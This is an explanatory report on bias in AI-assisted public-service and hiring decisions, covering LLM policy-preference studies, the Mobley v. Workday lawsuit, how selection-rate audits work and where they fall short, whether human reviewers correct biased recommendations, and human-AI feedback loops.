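If a model lacks an agency's sense of priorities, local knowledge might supply it. Le Coz, Liu and colleagues tested this in *What Would an LLM Do?* (2025), using policy choices instead of individual cases. They prepared 40 dilemmas each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau, plus ten that named no city. Each dilemma offered four policies. GPT-4.1 wrote nearly all of them, and researchers and experts reviewed them.

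Two experts from each city except Macau ranked the policies in ten local dilemmas. GPT-4.1's first choice matched theirs 50% of the time in Barcelona and South Bend and 55% in Johannesburg, compared with 25% for guessing. The two experts in each city agreed with each other no more often than that, at 50% in Barcelona and Johannesburg and 20% in South Bend. On the dilemmas that named no city, which one expert per city ranked, GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert six times out of ten, the Barcelona expert four times and the Johannesburg expert twice. This could be because GPT-4.1 learned mostly from American writing, which Le Coz and colleagues treat as a hypothesis, but it could equally reflect those three people's own views.

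The test of local context compared four other models with the main Johannesburg expert. The models agreed with the expert more often on the Johannesburg dilemmas than on the general ones. Telling the models to consider the local context increased agreement further, even on dilemmas that already described the city. These results are encouraging for an office that plans to give its model local documents.

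The evidence is thin, however, because it rests on ten dilemmas of each kind and one person's preferences. The added instruction also gave the models no new facts about Johannesburg. It told them to use what they had already learned and the details in the dilemma, so the test can't show what an office's own files would add. Agreement with an expert also doesn't show that a policy is fair to the people it affects.

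GPT-4.1 tended to choose policies that protect people from immediate physical danger, while the experts more often chose ones that build independence and social ties. For people living in vehicles in South Bend, GPT-4.1 preferred a monitored car park and the expert preferred grants to move them into stable rooms. The experts also considered local causes of exclusion, such as ethnicity in South Africa and religion in South Bend. A model that overlooks these causes could recommend safe shelter for everyone and still leave some groups excluded from the surrounding community.

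Le Coz and colleagues also simulated both sets of policies for three Barcelona dilemmas, and the model's choices met the simulated residents' needs slightly better. But another language model had translated each policy into rules for the simulation, and that model's assumptions may have produced the difference. Real residents could have judged the policies differently.

### What workers and unhoused people asked for

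Kuo, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, asked people directly affected by an allocation system what they thought of its design. A US county had used the system for over two years. The system, which is not a language model, uses government records to predict whether someone who stays homeless for another year will make repeated emergency room visits, enter a psychiatric hospital or go to jail, and turns the prediction into a priority score from 1 to 10.

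The 21 participants were four county workers, five staff of non-profit services, and 12 people who were or had been homeless. The researchers explained the system with eight comic strips, each about one design choice, such as which data to use. Each strip ended in a blank panel where the participant could suggest what the county should do. The researchers then showed what the county had done and asked for a response.

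Many participants objected to what the system predicted. Hospital stays and jail bookings cost public agencies money, and one service provider thought the score measured that cost more than harm to people. The records could also be misleading. Someone might visit an emergency room to escape the cold, while a person who stops going and moves into a tent may be getting worse. One county worker said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". A man who left a hospital after staff searched him three times would have looked healthier in the data because he avoided treatment. Young adults, people new to homelessness and patients of free clinics might have few records at all.

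Participants wanted the county to consider people's own accounts alongside the numbers, and to train workers to override a score when it was wrong. Workers could request a different assessment, but the county discouraged it. One worker had to argue hard for a man with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned buildings and scored only 3. All participants wanted regular chances to give feedback after the system launched. Some also questioned the purpose of ranking people at all. They wanted the county to provide more housing, or to use its data to connect people with other services.

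The paid raters who train a language model can't raise most of these points, because they only choose between answers. If both answers rely on hospital records, a rater's choice can't show that the sickest applicant has none. The comic strips let participants challenge the data, the target and the decision to use the system, and give reasons that a preference label would not record. Participants also had personal knowledge of the consequences, so they are closer to the raters Coyne describes as providing evidence than to those who extend a designer's judgement.

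This kind of feedback doesn't remove disagreement. One service provider thought a system that ignored race could not be equitable, while several unhoused participants wanted race left out. Kuo and colleagues recruited participants through county workers and service providers, so they probably missed people who avoid services altogether. They also did not change the system and test the result, so the study can't show that the suggestions would have reduced bias. Participants had no authority over the design, and some county staff doubted that people without technical training could contribute at all.

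A language model could read the personal accounts that the county's system ignored, but Gemma's care summaries show that a model might also leave out important details. The housing office could turn the participants' objections into tests. For example, it could write two versions of an applicant's note that describe the same illness, one recording frequent hospital visits and the other explaining that the applicant avoids hospitals because of past mistreatment. If the model marks only the first "urgent", it has made the error the county worker described.

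## Bias audits, human review and the Workday lawsuit

The people Kuo and colleagues interviewed had no power to change the county's scoring system. But people who think software has treated them unfairly can sue, and a judge can order the company to hand over some of its evidence. The most closely watched American case concerns hiring software from Workday, which says more than 11,500 organisations use its products.

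### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his allegations. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform, and that all of them turned him down. One was a job at Hewlett Packard with much the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggested to him that no person had read it.

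Mobley alleges that Workday trained its tools on biased data and that such tools can infer a person's race from details like the college they attended. He also says that some employers used personality tests on which people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse.

One of Mobley's allegations describes a form of bias amplification. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Mobley claims that a tool called Workday Assessment Connector can detect that an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday told the court that the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but the company had not yet offered evidence for this.

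The court has not described the disputed tools as language models, and its 2024 order refers only to artificial intelligence and machine learning. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. A language model could do all of this, but the case is not yet evidence of how language models behave. It is relevant here for its rulings on who is responsible.

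### Why a software supplier can be liable

According to Law and the Workplace (2024), the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. His revised complaint argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The federal laws against discrimination based on race, disability and age all define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that a supplier can be an agent if employers have handed it part of their traditional role, such as rejecting applicants. Employers also remain liable for the work they delegate.

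Lin illustrated the gap this closes with a supplier that sells a tool it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know this. If only employers could be liable, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. Most software suppliers still fall outside the rule. For example, if an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program took no part in the decision.

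In the same ruling, the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had given no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. His main remaining claims were of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent. To win, a claimant must show a significant disparity, identify the practice and prove that it caused the disparity.

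Lin has not found that the software discriminates. At that stage a judge has to treat the complaint's factual allegations as true and ask whether they make a plausible claim. A long run of rejections is weak statistical evidence of bias on its own. If every application had an independent 3% chance of success, about 5% of people who sent 100 applications would be rejected every time even without bias. Proving a disparity requires data on how the software treated other groups.

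In May 2025 Lin provisionally let people aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together, again without deciding whether the claim was true. Her ruling meant that other applicants would receive notice of the case and could join it, and more than 15,000 did.

### The June 2026 ruling

The plaintiffs later added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, although some of them lived in other states. On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss those claims. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the plaintiffs had alleged enough of a connection to California because Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Lin also ruled that Workday can be directly liable under the Act for its own part in screening, so the plaintiffs don't first have to show that a particular employer is liable.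 A supplier based in California could therefore face state-law claims from applicants elsewhere.

Lin also allowed a disability claim based on proxies to continue. According to HR Dive, one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the tools can detect medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives employment gaps as an example of such a proxy. The judge dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it, and did not rule on whether the bias exists.

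Workday says the claims are false. Its spokesperson told HR Dive that customers keep full control of hiring and that the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability." Leaving those traits out would not rule out bias, because proxies for them would remain. Workday also says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups.

The plaintiffs have not been able to see those tests. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the data was confidential between Workday and its lawyers, who had selected it to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to have their lawyers direct bias testing so that it stays confidential. Confidentiality may encourage companies to look for problems without fear of creating evidence against themselves.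 It also lets a company advertise its testing while applicants cannot check the results.

### Where the case stands

Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. By late September the plaintiffs had asked to make the lawsuit a class action, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the court to split up the existing age group. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

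Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the case. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation. If so, this is a serious weakness in an age discrimination case.

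Another of its arguments is less convincing. The plaintiffs reported being rejected or hearing nothing both from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected everywhere, so their reports would look similar for both groups of employers even if the features made a large difference. A better test would compare selection rates by age among all applicants to the same employers, before and after those employers switched a feature on.

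### What a selection-rate audit measures

A bias audit of a hiring tool usually starts with selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 48 of 120 applicants from group A and 24 of 80 from group B:

impact ratio = group B's selection rate / group A's selection rate = 30% / 40% = 0.75

Under the four-fifths guideline used in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination but not proof of it. Discrimination can also occur when the ratio is above 0.8.

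Chance can explain a low ratio when the groups are small. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would still occur about 15% of the time. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, it would occur less than once in 100,000 times. If a third group had only eight applicants, its ratio to group A would be 0.94 if the tool selected three of them and 0.63 if it selected two, so a single decision would determine whether the tool met the guideline.

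Checking one characteristic at a time can also conceal a large gap. The table shows invented selection rates for four groups of 100 applicants.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Black applicants | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| All | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The ratio is a perfect 1.0 for both race and gender, but the tool selects Black women 0.6 times as often as white women, and white men 0.6 times as often as Black men.

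Equal selection rates can also hide unequal errors. A tool might select 40 people from each of two groups of 100, where each group has 40 qualified people. If 36 of those selected from the first group are qualified, but only 20 of those from the second, the tool has rejected a tenth of the qualified people in the first group and half of those in the second. The impact ratio is still 1.0. An auditor needs an independent judgement of who was qualified to detect the difference.

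Finally, an audit applies only to the version of the system that the auditor tested. In the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks, Mistral's interview rates with the simple prompt give an impact ratio of about 0.98 for white candidates compared with Black candidates. Adding Meta's careers page and job details to the prompt lowers the ratio to about 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. New documents, stored memories or another round of feedback could have the same effect.

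### Who must test, and what applicants can find out

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring this kind of audit. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the city has enforced the law since July 2023, and an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring decisions must have an independent bias audit every year and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The required impact ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations of them, but not age or disability, so they would miss two of the main claims against Workday. A yearly audit can also be many months out of date when the employer changes a prompt.

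The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. In December 2025, the state comptroller concluded that enforcement had been ineffective for the previous two years, partly because the city had misrouted complaints and reviewed published audits only superficially. The city has agreed to most of the changes the comptroller recommended.

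State laws focus more on the outcome. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Connecticut goes further on responsibility. Since 1 October 2026 an employer there can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated tool. The law covers any score, ranking or recommendation that is a substantial factor in the decision, so a tool may still be covered when a manager makes the final choice. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. From October 2027 employers must also give notice of a tool's purpose and trade name, the kinds of data it uses and how it assesses people. An applicant who knows that a tool uses employment history can at least ask whether a career gap counted against them.

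Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a new law in May 2026. Mills describes a duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination but doesn't make clear which law imposes it. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority, but private lawsuits such as Mobley's can still go ahead.

The European Union's AI Act classes software that screens job applicants, or helps to decide who receives essential public benefits, as high-risk. Suppliers must assess such a system before selling it and again after a substantial modification. An organisation that adapts a model takes on the supplier's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or turns a general model into one. People can ask for an explanation of the system's part in a decision that significantly affects them. The Act originally set August 2026 as the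 start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for these uses. The timetable may have changed since, so organisations will need to check it.

### Does a human reviewer correct the bias?

Workday's main defence is that its customers' recruiters make the decisions. Whether that protects applicants depends on what recruiters do with a biased recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to screen candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations in 1,526 scenarios. The résumés were of comparable quality, and names and affinity-group memberships signalled whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them control how strongly the recommendations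 favoured one group.

Participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured a group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some biased recommendations influenced even people who thought the AI's advice was poor or unimportant.

The 90% figure is the most extreme result, and participants in an online study had less at stake than a recruiter who will have to work with the person hired. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that an unprejudiced reviewer can't be relied on to correct a tool's bias. Reading the model's explanations may not alert the reviewer to the bias either, as Karvonen and Marks's study showed.

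Participants who first took an implicit association test were 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against common stereotypes about race and status. The test is a timed sorting task intended to reveal automatic associations, in this case between the two. The improvement was modest compared with the effect of the recommendations, and the study doesn't show whether it would last through months of routine screening.

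The order of work may matter more, so the housing office could have caseworkers record their own view of a case before they see the model's label. The study's participants treated groups equally when they had no recommendation, but Wilson and colleagues didn't test that order, so the office would need to try it on some cases first. It should also give reviewers a random sample of cases that the model ranked low. Mobley alleges that applicants could advance only if they got past Workday's screening, and a recruiter who sees only the applicants who passed can't reverse the software's wrong rejections.

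### When people and models train each other

Reviewers' decisions often become the next version's training data. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this kind of feedback loop in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people looked briefly at a group of faces and judged whether they were more happy or more sad on average. They leaned slightly towards "sad". An algorithm trained on their answers leaned further the same way, and new participants who saw its answers gradually became more biased themselves. Bias was amplified less when people interacted with each other than when they interacted with the algorithm. An accurate algorithm improved people's judgements.

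Another of their experiments was closer to hiring. The image generator Stable Diffusion over-represented white men when asked for pictures of financial managers, and people who had seen its pictures became more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager. These short experiments with simple tasks show that bias can pass from people to a model and back, but they don't show how fast it would grow in a housing office.

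A simplified calculation shows what the speed depends on. Let m be how much a newly trained model multiplies the gap in last year's decisions, and let a be the share of the model's gap that survives human review. If reviewers add no bias of their own:

next year's gap = m × a × this year's gap

With m at 1.2 and a at 0.9, a 10-point gap grows by 8% a year and reaches 14.7 points after five years. If better review reduces a to 0.7, the gap shrinks to 4.2 points over the same period. Even imperfect review can reverse the trend, as long as m × a is below 1. The housing office could estimate both numbers each year by giving its paired notes to the new model and then to caseworkers, and comparing the gaps. It could also keep a set of cases that people decided without any recommendation, and use those for training.

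### What a crowd noticed, and what it accepted

Audits usually look at hiring, lending and other decisions that the auditor already suspects. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for bias in everyday choices and then asked 500 American adults which cases deserved investigation. GPT-5.4 used a national survey of how people spend their time to write scenarios, such as deciding whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. It then played 20 invented people from each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or political views, and chose one of two actions as each person. The researchers kept 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

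Some patterns recurred across unrelated scenarios. In 20 cases with a choice between formal and informal channels, simulated Native Americans and Pacific Islanders chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. In public services, an assistant that assumes a Native American applicant would rather phone than fill in an online form may leave that person with no written record for an appeal. In nearly half of all cases, every character in at least one group made the same choice, although each had a different background and personality.

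The 506 cases don't show how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it. They could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it produced no significant difference. With four attempts at a 5% threshold, chance could produce a "significant" result for as many as 19% of the combinations of activity and characteristic they tested. When they ran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices fell in a similar order more than 92% of the time, so most of the cases are probably not due to chance. But all three models played the same invented characters, whose preferences a language model had written, and some of the agreement may come from stereotypes in those descriptions. The characters' identities were also stated explicitly, whereas a real assistant often has to infer who its user is.

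The 500 participants made 8,010 pairwise choices among the 306 cases. They gave priority to cases with high stakes and to cases where a whole group had acted alike. They agreed on repeated comparisons only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. The size of the difference between groups affected priority only for political views. A council that investigated only its largest differences between groups would therefore miss many of the cases people worried about.

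The crowd also overlooked some biases. Participants often considered whether a result seemed realistic, and some dismissed a stereotype because they believed it. In one scenario, simulated women were more likely than men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this portrayed women as fearful, while another thought it was what a woman would do. The crowd gave cases about gender identity the lowest priority overall, even though the models repeatedly portrayed non-binary people as avoiding others. One such case, in which every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, ranked 276th out of 306.

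Alexander and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into a ranking. A well-founded objection raised by only a few people can therefore get a low average score and be overlooked, as can happen in a reward model. They recommend keeping dissenting explanations alongside the ranking and deliberately including the communities that the cases portray. For the housing office, this would mean paying applicants from those communities to inspect its paired results, and investigating a specific objection even if most other testers saw nothing wrong.
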